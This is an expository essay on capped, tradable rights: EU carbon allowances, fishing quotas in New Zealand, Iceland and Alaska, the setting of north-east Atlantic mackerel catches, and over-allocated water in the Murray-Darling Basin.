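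Critics reply that each extra tonne the system allows must be offset by cuts elsewhere in the economy or it will add to emissions. They also worry that a looser cap would hurt companies that have already invested in cleaner plants, because it lowers the price of allowances and helps competitors who waited. Dozens of investment organisations asked for a predictable system, arguing that "policy stability is the cheapest investment stimulus available to the EU". Those that have financed clean technology have a financial interest in high carbon prices, just as steelmakers have one in low prices.

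### A second market for fuel

The EU plans to open a separate market, ETS2, in 2028 for emissions from road transport, buildings and smaller industry. Fuel suppliers will have to buy all their allowances at auction and will pass on the cost to drivers and households, who won't need allowances.

Voters will notice this price at petrol stations and in heating bills, so politicians have tried to soften it in advance. In June 2026 the Council and Parliament agreed that when the price passes €45 (in 2020 prices), a reserve can release 40 million allowances, about 4% of a year's cap, instead of 20 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*. The price may keep rising after the release, so this isn't a true ceiling. In July ten countries, including Italy and Poland, unsuccessfully asked the Commission to reconsider this market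 too.

### What a cap is worth if governments keep reopening it

Within any one year, the EU's limit is firm. A company that lacks an allowance for a tonne it emitted pays a fine of more than €100 and still has to hand over the allowance later. The 2026 proposals do not change this. But companies don't know how many allowances the EU will issue over the next twenty years, which they need to know before they rebuild a factory.

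Suppose a steelmaker can install a furnace that cuts emissions at a cost of €90 a tonne over its lifetime. If it expects allowances to cost €110 under the current cap, it should build the furnace. But if it thinks there is an even chance that politicians will loosen the cap and the price will be €60, the expected price is only €85, and it is better off waiting. When many companies wait because they doubt the cap will last, the cap becomes more expensive to meet, which strengthens the case for loosening it.

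A cap that nobody could change would probably have been worse. The EU would still have its surplus of 2 billion allowances, and the price might have stayed near €5, much as the American sulfur market declined when nobody could tighten its cap. The 2018 and 2023 revisions both made the system stricter, and the second roughly doubled the rate at which the cap falls. Even the Commission's slower path would put the 2040 cap well below the level implied by the 2018 rules.

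Changes to the supply of allowances harm investment less when they follow a published formula than when they follow a political crisis, because companies can work out in advance what the reserve will do if 1,200 million allowances are in circulation. But companies can rely on the formula only if governments don't change it. In 2023 the EU promised to keep the reserve's 24% rate until 2030, and in 2026 the Commission proposed to halve it in 2028.

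## Fishing quotas in New Zealand, Iceland and Alaska

An individual transferable quota (ITQ) is a share of the total allowable catch (TAC), so a 0.5% quota allows 100 tonnes under a TAC of 20,000 tonnes and 75 tonnes under one of 15,000. Supporters expect ITQs to make fishing safer and more profitable and to keep fish stocks healthy. New Zealand, Iceland and Alaska have used them for decades, and their experience supports the claim about profits much better than the claim about fish stocks.

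### The race to fish

A total allowable catch (TAC) alone limits the fleet's total catch but not each boat's share. Suppose 20 boats share a TAC of 1,000 tonnes and each can land 5 tonnes a day. The season lasts ten days and each boat lands 50 tonnes. If one owner buys a bigger engine and lands 10 tonnes a day, that boat takes about 95 tonnes before the season closes and the others get about 48 each. So the other owners buy bigger engines too. The season then lasts five days, and each boat lands 50 tonnes again, but every owner has a new engine to pay for.

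If each boat has a 5% quota instead, it can catch its 50 tonnes at any time of year. A faster boat brings in no extra fish, so owners can wait for good weather or a better price. An owner with high costs can also sell quota to one with lower costs. But the fleet still lands 1,000 tonnes, so any benefit to the stock must come from the size of the total allowable catch or from how well the fleet keeps to it.

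Alaska's halibut fleet used to race to catch fish. In the last years before quotas, the season was open for only a few days a year, and the fleet landed about 43 million pounds in that time, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*. The Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission describes crowded fishing grounds where boats got in each other's way, lost gear and wasted fish. In 1995 the US government introduced quotas for halibut and for sablefish, a valuable deep-water species.

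The figures below come from the North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota Management* (2016).

| Alaska halibut | 1992–94 average | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with fishing, as a share of the longest possible season | 1% | 77% | 68% |
| Boats | 3,350 | 1,210 | 920 |
| TAC (million pounds) | 47.1 | 50.2 | 16.0 |
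| Landings (million pounds) | 48.2 | 49.3 | 15.8 |
| Revenue (millions of 2010 dollars) | 87 | 223 | 90 |

In 2007 the fleet landed about as much halibut as it had before quotas, with roughly a third as many boats and two and a half times the revenue. Revenue rose partly because a long season let the fleet sell more fresh fish. About 20% of the halibut went to the fresh market before 1995, compared with an average of 48% over the next two decades. Other things affected prices too. Revenue fell from $142 million in 1997 to $89 million in 1998, although landings rose slightly.

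Fishermen also abandoned less gear. Abandoned gear keeps killing fish. In the ten years before quotas, lost gear killed between 0.77 million and 3.27 million pounds of halibut a year, compared with less than 0.3 million afterwards.

The improvement in safety is harder to measure. The Council found slightly fewer hazards after 1995, but 15 people died in the two fisheries between 2001 and 2015. A fisherman who can stay in port during a storm is surely safer than one who has two days to earn a year's halibut income, but many accidents have causes other than racing.

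Alaska's Bering Sea crab fisheries switched to quotas in 2005. The government gave quotas to processing companies as well as boat owners, so boats had to deliver most of their crab to a company with matching quota. About two-thirds of the boats fishing for red king crab dropped out in the first season. Crew deaths were rare after the change, but they had already been falling since 1999, when the Coast Guard began checking boats before they left port.

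A single fishery's season may grow longer for reasons other than quotas. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) studied 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares, which include individual transferable quotas (ITQs) and similar rights. They paired each fishery with a similar one that had not adopted catch shares and compared the timing of catches before and after the change. On average, catch shares spread fishing over a longer season. A few exceptions occurred where boats caught several species, because some fishermen hurried to catch the less valuable ones and then took their time over the rest. This is strong evidence that quotas slow the race to fish, though a longer season doesn't necessarily mean more fish in the sea.

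### New Zealand's quotas in tonnes

On 1 October 1986 New Zealand introduced individual transferable quotas (ITQs) for most of its fisheries. An official who worked on the system told NIWA, a New Zealand research institute, that inshore fisheries had been "on the verge of economic collapse". Mace and Sissenwine (1992), in *ITQs in New Zealand*, are less sure how bad the situation was, because the government had hardly tried other limits on fishing and had little information about most stocks.

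New Zealand's first quotas were permanent rights to a fixed number of tonnes a year. To set them for inshore species, the government averaged each fisherman's catches from the best two of three years in the early 1980s. It told 1,800 fishermen what their catch records were, and about 1,400 appealed, many successfully. Because fishermen had different best years, their records added up to more than the fleet had caught in any one of those years. The snapper records came to 12,200 tonnes, although the fleet had landed only 8,600 tonnes in 1985–86 and the government wanted a total allowable catch of 6,500 tonnes.

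New Zealand's government paid NZ$42.4 million to buy back the right to catch 15,700 tonnes of various species a year, and cut the remaining quotas by another 9,500 tonnes. Mace and Sissenwine suspect that fishermen had inflated their records because they expected quotas. If so, much of the money bought rights to catch fish that nobody would have caught anyway.

Fixed tonnages also made every later cut expensive for the government. The buyback cost an average of about NZ$2,700 per tonne. At that price, lowering a TAC from 20,000 tonnes to 15,000 would cost NZ$13.5 million. Raising a TAC brought in money, because the government could sell the extra quota. It earned NZ$84.2 million from selling and leasing quota in the first three years, including NZ$53.2 million for hoki, a white fish that New Zealand exports. It had raised the hoki TAC from 100,000 tonnes to 250,000, partly because of a single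 sonar survey that turned out to have greatly overestimated the stock.

Early plans for New Zealand's quota system included a fund to buy back quota when stocks declined, but the government never set it up and spent the income on other things. Then scientists found that orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-water fish, was much less productive than they had thought. Buying back enough quota to follow their advice would have cost between NZ$60 million and NZ$150 million for this species alone.

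From 1 April 1990, the government changed the quotas to percentages of the total allowable catch (TAC). To win the industry's support, it froze the annual fees on quota for five years and promised to use the money to compensate holders for cuts. The promise was weaker than it sounded, because orange roughy and hoki supplied much of the fee income and were also among the species most likely to need large cuts. Under the new system, the government could lower a TAC without buying back quota, but Mace and Sissenwine expected holders to now push for a higher TAC whenever fish seemed plentiful.

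By 1990, three and a half years into the quota system, there was little evidence that fish stocks had improved. That is a short time for long-lived species, so it is only weak evidence against the system. The New Zealand Rock Lobster Industry Council's *Quota Management System (QMS)* reports that lobsters have become much more abundant since they came under quotas in 1990. The council represents the quota holders, and its figures can't be used to separate the effect of dividing the catch from the effect of limiting it.

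### Fish without a quota and the 2026 reform

A net rarely catches only the species its owner has quota for. New Zealand let fishermen buy quota after landing the fish, count up to 10% of extra catch against next year's quota, or use quota for certain other species. Otherwise they had to pay the government for the extra fish. If the payment is too low, crews will go after fish they have no quota for, and if it is too high, they will throw the fish overboard. Even a payment equal to the full dock price was sometimes too low, because companies with their own factories could still profit from processing the fish. In 1987–88 catches exceeded the quota in 33 of 169 management units (a unit is usually one species in one area), by as much as 74%.

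New Zealand still charges these payments, now called deemed values. The government introduced a fisheries reform bill on 18 March 2026. The bill would have made deemed values more flexible and set deadlines for court challenges to fisheries decisions, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Fisheries reform*. It would also have let crews return quota species to the sea while a camera or an observer was monitoring them, and removed minimum sizes for some commercially caught species, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026).

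Recreational fishers objected strongly to the change in minimum sizes. Their campaign group LegaSea argued that the bill favoured companies with large quotas, and said more than 27,000 people had made submissions on the earlier proposals, most of them opposed. By the end of April the government had dropped the plan to let commercial boats land undersized fish and count them against quota (Edwards, 2026, *Shane Jones pleads with MPs over Fisheries Amendment Bill*). On 18 June Jones, the fisheries minister, said the bill would not go ahead this term (Pearse, 2026, *Controversial fisheries reforms abandoned, minister cites 'disharmony' in Parliament*).

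The industry body Seafood New Zealand was disappointed because it wanted rules that were faster and less costly to follow. The Environmental Defence Society, a conservation group, had asked MPs to scrap the bill because it considers the whole quota system "outdated 1980s thinking" and wants much deeper reform, according to Scoop's *EDS Urges MPs To Scrap The Fisheries Amendment Bill*.

### Iceland's cod

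Iceland gave individual boats cod quotas in 1984, and a 1990 law made them fully transferable. At first the quotas did little to protect the cod. The fleet landed 390,000 tonnes in 1987, 60,000 more than the total allowable catch, partly because many boat owners could still choose a limit on fishing days instead of a quota. Scientists recommended a catch of 300,000 tonnes for 1989 but only 130,000 for 1994–95, according to the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Cod Gadus morhua* (2026).

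In 1995 Iceland began to set the cod TAC by a formula, at 25% of the weight of all cod aged four and older. It later lowered this to 20%. The current rule takes the average of that 20% and the previous year's TAC, so that catches don't change too suddenly. (If the spawning stock falls below 220,000 tonnes, the percentage falls too.) The recommendation for 2026–27 works out as follows, from an estimated stock of about 998,000 tonnes:

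(0.20 × 998,000 + 203,822) / 2 ≈ 201,700 tonnes

After the change to 20%, cod landings rose from about 139,000 tonnes in 2007–08 to 272,000 in 2020–21, then fell to 225,000 in 2024–25. The institute expects a spawning stock of about 370,000 tonnes in 2027, compared with a record low of 125,000. Cod have grown slowly in recent years, probably because there are fewer capelin, the small fish they eat. Catches are unlikely to rise in the next two or three years, since fewer cod than usual hatched in 2021 and 2022, according to FiskerForum.

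The cod's recovery probably owes more to the formula for setting the TAC than to the quotas. Boats had quotas during both the decline and the recovery, but Iceland changed how it set the TAC in between. Quotas may still have helped indirectly, by giving their holders a reason to accept a cautious formula. The Icelandic figures can't show whether the government could have adopted one without quota holders' support.

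### Fewer owners, boats and ports

Fleets become more efficient partly because some people stop fishing. In New Zealand's first two years of ITQs, the ten largest holders increased their share of all quota from 57% to 80%. The law at the time barred a company from holding more than 20% of the quota for any species, or 35% in any one area. Iceland limits each company to 12% of the total value of all quotas.

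Alaska set much tighter limits. One boat may land at most 0.5% of the total allowable catch of halibut, a limit of about 86,000 pounds in 2015, and further rules limit how much quota one person may hold. Most quota is tied to a boat size class, so the owners of large boats can't buy it all. People who buy quota for boats that don't process their catch generally have to be on board when that quota is fished. The ownership and boat limits still applied in 2026, according to NOAA Fisheries' *2026 Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Permits for the Halibut and Sablefish fishery*.

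The number of halibut boats nonetheless fell by almost three-quarters between the early 1990s and 2014. Many people had received too little quota to justify a fishing trip. In November 1995, 3,048 holders had less than 11% of the halibut quota between them, while 451 had 62%, according to *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*. Small holders often sold their quota or fished it from someone else's boat.

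The Council estimates that crews lost several thousand jobs. Those who stayed probably earn more over a season and have steadier, safer work, but they get a smaller share of each boat's revenue. They had little bargaining power because the government gave quota to people who owned or leased boats and hardly any to those who only worked on them. By 2015, people who had received no quota at the start held 56% of the halibut quota, though they generally had to buy it.

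Alaska's rules against absentee owners worked less well. The first recipients could still hire a skipper to fish their quota, and hired skippers' share of the halibut TAC rose from 13% in 1995 to 40% in 2014. For sablefish it reached 55%. The Council cites an estimate by Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew that restrictions on who could buy which quota lowered its value by $117 million for halibut and $39 million for sablefish over the life of the program. Alaska gave up that money to keep more small boats in the fishery, which seems reasonable if voters want fishing towns as well as cheap fish.

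Rural Alaskans' share of the quota held in the state barely changed, rising three percentage points for halibut and falling two for sablefish. But quota and landings moved away from villages without a road or an airport, because fresh halibut has to reach the market quickly. About 90% of the companies that had processed halibut before 1995 stopped, and many new buyers entered. From 2004 the government let 42 small coastal communities buy quota together and lease it to residents. Iceland sets aside part of its catch for small coastal boats and struggling villages. A village can't stop a local boat owner from selling quota to a buyer elsewhere, so it needs either its own quota or a rule that keeps some of the fish nearby.

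### Whether quotas protect fish stocks

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that quotas protect fish. It used catch records for 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had individual transferable quotas (ITQs) by 2003. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. About 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, but ITQ fisheries were only about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest.

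Because governments might have given quotas mainly to fisheries that were already healthy, Costello and colleagues compared ITQ fisheries with similar fisheries in the same ecosystem, or with fisheries for the same or closely related species. Each extra year under ITQs lowered the chance of collapse by 0.37 to 0.54 percentage points, depending on the comparison. In fisheries without ITQs, the proportion that had collapsed was rising by 0.54 points a year, so quotas roughly cancelled the trend. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had switched to ITQs in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003.

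However, an ITQ is a share of a TAC, and many of the other fisheries had no TAC. The study therefore compares fisheries that had a catch limit, regular monitoring and quotas with many that had none of these. Matching fisheries by species or ecosystem doesn't solve this problem, and neither does comparing a fishery with its own past if the government introduced the TAC and the quotas together, as New Zealand did for many inshore stocks.

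A fairer test compares quota fisheries with others that also have a catch limit. In a 2010 study of North American fisheries, the ecologist Timothy Essington found that catch shares made catches and fishing pressure steadier from year to year but did not, on average, make stocks larger.

Catches are also a poor measure of how many fish are left. If a government cuts a TAC sharply to let a stock recover, the stock can look collapsed. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that their measure probably counts too many collapses, but no worldwide record of fish numbers existed to use instead. The measure can also miss a serious decline. Alaska's halibut landings fell by 73% between 2002 and 2014, which would not count as a collapse if 2002 had been the record year.

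The halibut decline happened while almost every boat had a secure quota and the fleet kept within its TAC. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council reports that biologists have found no direct link between the quotas and the size of either stock. Environmental conditions seem to matter a great deal. Alaska's sablefish have recently benefited from a strong group of young fish born in 2019, helped by unusually warm water, according to Saving Seafood (2025). But billions of Bering Sea snow crab disappeared after a marine heatwave, and in 2022 the state closed the fishery for the first time, although crabbers had held quotas for 17 years. Pacific halibut remain scarce. The 2026 season ran for more than eight months, from 26 March to 7 December, but the commercial limit for the whole coast, including Canada, was only 19.32 million pounds, according to National Fisherman's *Catch limits down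 slightly for Pacific halibut fishery*.

Quotas have some direct effects on fish. Alaska's halibut fleet sometimes exceeded its total allowable catch before quotas began in 1995, but did not in the following two decades. Sablefish boats threw away less than half as much fish of other species as before. But they threw away more sablefish, a likely sign of highgrading, in which crews discard less valuable fish to save their quota for more valuable ones.

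The claim that quotas make fishing more profitable is well supported, at least for those who keep their quota, and quotas probably also make fishing safer. They produce healthier stocks only where the total allowable catch (TAC) is low enough and the fleet keeps to it. If the TAC is too high, quotas can help a fleet overfish at a lower cost.

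## When the total is more than the resource can bear

Every country that fishes for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic sets its fleet a quota in tonnes. The combined quotas have exceeded scientific advice every year since 2010, and by 2025 the stock had fallen below the level at which it breeds reliably. Farmers in Australia's Murray-Darling Basin hold equally exact rights to water, and for years they took so much, mostly legally, that the river often failed to reach the sea. In both places the shares were clear and most users kept to them, despite some water theft and overfishing, but the shares added up to more than the fish stock or the river could sustain.

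### How scientists arrive at a catch limit

European governments get most of their advice on catches from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which brings together marine scientists from 20 countries. Its mackerel advice for 2026, *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), is a good example of its work.

Scientists start by estimating the stock. Nobody can count mackerel directly, so the scientists combine an egg survey done every three years, a yearly trawl survey, the ages of the fish in the catch and the number of tagged fish that are found again. A statistical model then finds the numbers of fish that best fit this evidence. For 2025 the estimate was 2.74 million tonnes of mackerel old enough to spawn.

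ICES compares this estimate with two reference levels. The lower one, the limit, is 3.07 million tonnes, the smallest stock that has produced plenty of young fish in the past. Because the estimate may be wrong, ICES adds a safety margin to get the higher one, the trigger:

trigger = limit × e^(1.65 × 0.179) ≈ 4.12 million tonnes

The 0.179 measures how uncertain the stock estimate is, and 1.65 is the number of standard deviations that leaves a 5% chance of error on one side. So if scientists estimate the stock at exactly the trigger, there is about a 95% chance that the real stock is above the limit.

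The last ingredient is a target fishing rate, which for mackerel is 0.191. Fishing at that rate would remove about 17% of the adult fish in a year if nothing else killed them. ICES recommends the full rate when the stock is at or above the trigger and lowers it in proportion when the stock is below:

0.191 × 2.74 / 4.12 ≈ 0.127

This gives a catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026. But the stock was also below the limit, and ICES then advises a catch small enough to give the stock at least an even chance of getting back above the limit by the following year. That catch was 174,357 tonnes.

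| Catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Where the figure comes from | Chance that the stock is below the limit in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no fishing | 39% |
| 174,357 | ICES advice | 50% |
| 299,010 | rate lowered in proportion | 57% |
| 435,390 | full target rate | 65% |
| 755,143 | same catch as in 2025 | 79% |

These percentages depend heavily on fish that nobody had measured yet. Mackerel aged two and three make up more than 40% of the forecast stock for 2027, and scientists estimated their numbers by assuming that breeding would stay as poor as it had been since 2017. In its *PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026), the Pelagic Advisory Council, which advises the EU on behalf of the fishing industry and other interested groups, objects that ICES's mackerel specialists had based this assumption on the years since 2014, and that the group drafting the advice changed it. The council thinks the specialists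 should decide such questions.

### How far ministers depart from the advice

In the EU, scientists advise on the total allowable catch (TAC), but ministers set it. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter et al., 2016) compared the TACs set between 2001 and 2015 with the scientific advice. Ministers exceeded the advice in about seven out of ten decisions, and on average they set TACs about 20% above the advised level.

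They have improved since then. The European Commission (2025) reports that ministers set 81% of the 2026 catch limits in the Atlantic and the straits between Denmark and Sweden in line with advice on maximum sustainable yield, the largest average catch a stock can support in the long run. This is a share of the number of limits, not of the tonnage they allow, and it covers only stocks that the EU manages alone, which excludes mackerel. The Commission could not support the ministers' deal for the Mediterranean.

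Ministers openly consider more than ICES advice. In October 2026 they set the 2027 limits for the Baltic by starting from that advice and adding environmental, social and economic considerations, according to B.T.'s *EU-aftale vil opretholde forbud mod at lystfiskere fanger torsk* (2026). They raised the quota for central Baltic herring by 71%. Baltic cod are still in such poor condition that boats may land them only as bycatch, meaning fish caught while fishing for other species.

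Norway and Russia jointly set a TAC for cod in the Barents Sea. For 2025, scientists advised 311,587 tonnes and the two governments settled on 340,000, about 9% more. Bye (2026), in *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027*, reports that the cod quota will rise in 2027 for the first time in six years. The two governments agree on a total every year despite being on very bad terms, while six coastal governments and Russia have failed to agree on one for mackerel.

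### North-east Atlantic mackerel

The mackerel TAC used to follow scientific advice closely. From 2000 to 2004 the advice totalled 3.09 million tonnes and the agreed TACs 3.08 million, although fleets caught about 14% more than the advice. Then mackerel began to spread north and west into waters where they had been rare. Icelandic boats caught 4,222 tonnes in 2006 and 112,286 in 2008. The Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011.

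Iceland understandably wanted some of the mackerel in its own waters, but the countries that already fished for mackerel did not cut their quotas to make room. Since 2010 there has been no total allowable catch that every country accepts, and each government declares its own quota.

| Year | ICES advice (tonnes) | Agreed TAC, or sum of national quotas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 545,000 | 532,000 | −2% |
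| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | +81% |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | +49% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | +32% |

Mackerel catches since 2010 have exceeded the advised level by 39% on average, according to ICES. Overfishing may not be the only cause of the decline, since mackerel have also bred poorly in recent years, but it left the stock less able to withstand poor breeding.

A country has two reasons to claim more than the others will accept. If a country with 12% of the fishery catches an extra 10,000 tonnes, it keeps the whole extra catch, while the others bear most of the loss to future catches. Governments also use past catches to argue for future shares, so a country that holds back may weaken its claim. Congress avoided the second problem with sulfur allowances by basing them on years that had already passed, but no authority can impose a base year on the mackerel countries.

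ICES's advice for 2026 meant cutting mackerel catches by 77%. In November 2025 the EU asked the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters, to adopt limits at the advised level, but most of the commission's members refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*. The UK's environment department said the coastal states should first agree on a total among themselves.

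The following month four of them did. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a TAC of 299,010 tonnes and divides most of it between Norway (26.40%), the UK (30.55%), the Faroe Islands (12.00%) and Iceland (10.50%). The four shares add up to 79.45%, or about 237,600 tonnes, which is 36% more than ICES had advised for all countries combined.

Russia then set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the same TAC, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). With Russia included, the claims passed 305,000 tonnes, which exceeded the four governments' own TAC even without counting catches by the EU or Greenland. EU ministers had provisionally cut their quota by 70%, in line with the advice, according to EUbusiness. The EU fishing industry complained in a statement carried by Fish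 Focus that the deal "effectively rewards" countries that had set themselves excessive quotas. The complaint is reasonable, although the industry also wants a bigger share for itself.

Countries had already traded shares as part of the deal. Before these transfers, the UK's share was 25.36% and Norway's was 28.24%. The transfers redistributed the shares but left their sum at 79.45%.

In September 2026 the Norwegian marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, expected countries to catch about 400,000 tonnes of mackerel that year, more than twice what ICES had advised but only about half of the 2025 catch. Its *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) puts the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit, because of the lower catch and a decent number of two-year-old fish. ICES doubled its advice to 352,938 tonnes for 2027 because the stock was no longer below the limit.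 Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut, since countries were catching so much more than ICES had recommended. Even if countries follow the new advice, there is a 33% risk that the stock will be below the limit in 2028.

The four governments' deal runs through 2028. If they adopt the new advice as their TAC and keep their shares, they will take about 280,400 tonnes and leave 72,500 for everyone else. Russia's 22.5% would come to 79,400 tonnes, more than the entire remainder. New rules from August 2026 limit Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes and bar other members of the fisheries commission from refuelling boats that exceed this limit or taking fish from them. Russia has caught about 90% of its mackerel in those waters in the past, so the rules could matter a great deal if other countries enforce them. The EU and Greenland would still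 have to take their catch from what remains, which the EU industry already considers too little, according to World Fishing.

### The ministers' case

Governments that exceed the advice usually give some mix of the same reasons, and these are better than critics tend to admit.

One reason to set a higher total is to protect jobs. A fleet that loses 77% of its catch in a year may lose boats, crews and processing plants that won't return when the fish do. The four governments' TAC was still 60% below the previous year's catch, and by ICES's figures the extra catch raised the risk of the stock staying below the limit from 50% to 57%. A minister could reasonably accept that added risk to keep a harbour in business. But governments can make the same argument every year, and the sum of the quotas was too high in all sixteen years from 2010 to 2025.

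Mixed catches cause a different problem. Suppose a boat catches one tonne of cod with every 20 tonnes of haddock. If its cod quota is two tonnes and the law forbids throwing cod back, it has to stop after 40 tonnes of haddock, even if it has quota for 100. With no cod quota, it couldn't fish for haddock. Ministers therefore allow some catch of a species that scientists would rather leave alone, as they do with Baltic cod. Mixed catches can justify a small bycatch quota, but that reasoning does little to excuse high quotas for mackerel, which boats mostly catch in large shoals with few other fish.

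Some recent evidence supports the argument about uncertainty. ICES had forecast about 2.7 million tonnes of spawning mackerel for 2026, and the latest estimate is 3.2 million. In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing Scottish mackerel catchers and processors, says the improvement "vindicates" the decision on the 2026 TAC. The scientists seem to have been too pessimistic about young fish. But the governments did not know this when they chose the higher figure, so the good outcome doesn't show that the risk was sensible.

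If uncertainty were the main reason for departing from the advice, one would also expect ministers to set TACs below it about as often as above. When there was a single agreed mackerel TAC, ministers set it below the advice in 2000, 2002 and 2004.

The Faroese government defended the TAC on more technical grounds, saying it followed "ICES' Fmsy principle", according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. This is half true, because the 299,010 tonnes come from ICES's formula for a stock below the trigger, but the governments left out the stricter step that applied because the stock was below the limit.

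### Iceland's rule for cod

Iceland, one of the countries that overclaimed mackerel, is also known for restraint with cod. Sæmundsson (2026), in *Hafró leggur til minni þorskkvóta en mikla aukningu í loðnu*, reports that the country's formula for the total allowable catch of cod means a 1% cut for 2026–27. Scientists calculate the limit from the formula, which leaves ministers little to negotiate.

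Averaging with the previous year's TAC makes cuts more gradual, so boat owners can plan for them. If the stock estimate for 2026 had been 20% lower, the TAC would have fallen by about 11%, with more cuts to follow if the estimate stayed low. But the rule also reacts slowly to a real decline until the spawning stock gets very small.

A rule fixed in advance still depends on a government willing to keep or tighten it, and Iceland's government did not do so at first. In 2000, after scientists found they had overestimated the cod, it changed the formula so that the TAC couldn't fall by more than 30,000 tonnes in a year. This weakened the rule just as it began to require painful cuts. In 2007 the government accepted a cut from 193,000 tonnes to 130,000, far more than that limit would have allowed, and it later adopted the lower 20% rate.

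Iceland has been more careful with cod than with mackerel, probably as much because of where the fish swim as because of the formula. Icelandic cod mostly stay in Icelandic waters, so Iceland gets nearly all the benefit of leaving some in the sea. If Iceland leaves mackerel in the sea, Norwegian boats may catch them. Copying the cod formula for mackerel would therefore not be enough without an agreement on shares.

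### Too many rights to the Murray-Darling

The Murray-Darling Basin covers about a seventh of Australia, and New England Times' *Basin review names urgent reforms* (2026) reports that one in ten Australians live and work there. For most of the twentieth century, state governments issued licences to take water, often for very little money. Some holders used only part of their water and others used none. The result was over-allocation, meaning people held rights to more water than they could take without badly damaging the rivers.

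In 1995 the governments agreed to cap yearly diversions at what the dams, pumps and farms of 1993–94 would have taken in the same weather. The cap stopped diversions from growing, but it was based on past use rather than an estimate of what the rivers needed. Rose's complaint about how regulators choose a total fits this case closely.

Trade at first worsened the problem of surplus rights. A farmer who had never used a licence could now sell it to someone who would. To keep total use under the cap, states then had to give regular users less water for each licence, so people who had relied on their water for decades lost some of it to the buyers of previously unused licences.

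Water rights in the Basin now have two parts. The entitlement is a lasting right to a share of the available water, and the allocation is the volume it yields in a particular season. If the state announces an allocation of 40%, the holder of a 100-megalitre entitlement gets 40 megalitres (a megalitre is a million litres). Entitlements differ in reliability. In the drought year of 2018–19, general-security entitlements on the New South Wales side of the Murray got 0%, while high-security ones still got most of their water. Holders can sell either the entitlement or a single season's allocation.

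The river can run short even though allocations shrink in dry years, because the state calculates how much water farms can use by rules that protect farms first, and the river gets much of what is left. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, estimated in 2008 that if climate change reduced the Basin's surface water by 11%, diversions would fall by only 4%, while the flow out to sea would fall by 24%. It also found that the river had stopped flowing through its mouth 40% of the time, compared with 1% without dams and irrigation. Between 2002 and 2010, dredgers had to keep the mouth open. This happened even though most valleys stayed within the cap in most years.

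### The Basin Plan and the cost of buying water back

The national government passed a Water Act in 2007, and the 2012 Basin Plan set new limits under it. Across the Basin, average surface-water use was to fall from 13,623 gigalitres a year to 10,873, a cut of 2,750, or about a fifth. (A gigalitre is a thousand megalitres.) The limits took effect in 2019.

Governments later reduced the amount of water they had to recover. They subtracted 605 gigalitres in return for engineering works, such as gates and pumps that flood a wetland with less water, and another 70 gigalitres in the northern Basin. That left 2,075 gigalitres to recover. The Plan also aimed to recover an extra 450 gigalitres for the environment, but only if doing so caused no social or economic harm.

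The government bought entitlements from willing farmers and left the water in the rivers, though it could have met the target by lowering everyone's allocations. By 2023 it had bought about 1,230 gigalitres for roughly A$2.5 billion, around A$2,000 a megalitre. It recovered most of the rest by paying for better irrigation equipment and keeping part of the water saved, which brought the total to about 2,100 gigalitres.

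Irrigation towns disliked the purchases, and in 2015 parliament limited them to 1,500 gigalitres. Subsidising equipment was more popular, but in *Economics of Water Recovery in the Murray-Darling Basin* (2018), Grafton and Wheeler found buybacks much more cost-effective. They also point out that some of the "saved" water was never lost, because water that leaks from a channel often seeps back into the river or the ground. Lining the channel can therefore give the government a new entitlement while adding less water to the river than the entitlement states. More than ten years after recovery began, they found no Basin-wide relationship between the volumes recovered and the flow at the river's mouth. Drought made such a relationship harder to detect, so the finding doesn't prove that the water did no good, and it may have helped particular wetlands. But the volume of rights recovered is a poor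 measure of success.

### Was 2,750 gigalitres enough?

The Water Act requires the Murray-Darling Basin Authority to set limits at an "environmentally sustainable level of take", beyond which use would compromise important wetlands, other ecosystems or the long-term productivity of the water resource. In 2010 the Authority published a guide suggesting that the environment needed at least 3,000 gigalitres more, and perhaps as much as 7,600. Farmers burned copies of the guide, and the final figure was 2,750 gigalitres, below the guide's minimum.

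South Australia, at the downstream end of the river, set up a Royal Commission under the barrister Bret Walker. His report, published in January 2019, found that the Authority had broken the law by trading off the environment's needs against the economy's, when the Act required it to work out the sustainable level from science first. According to Walker, the Authority's managers had decided that the figure "had to start with a 'two'". He accused the Authority of maladministration, and of ignoring climate change by assuming in its modelling that the weather of the past century would continue. He recommended a new limit and more buybacks.

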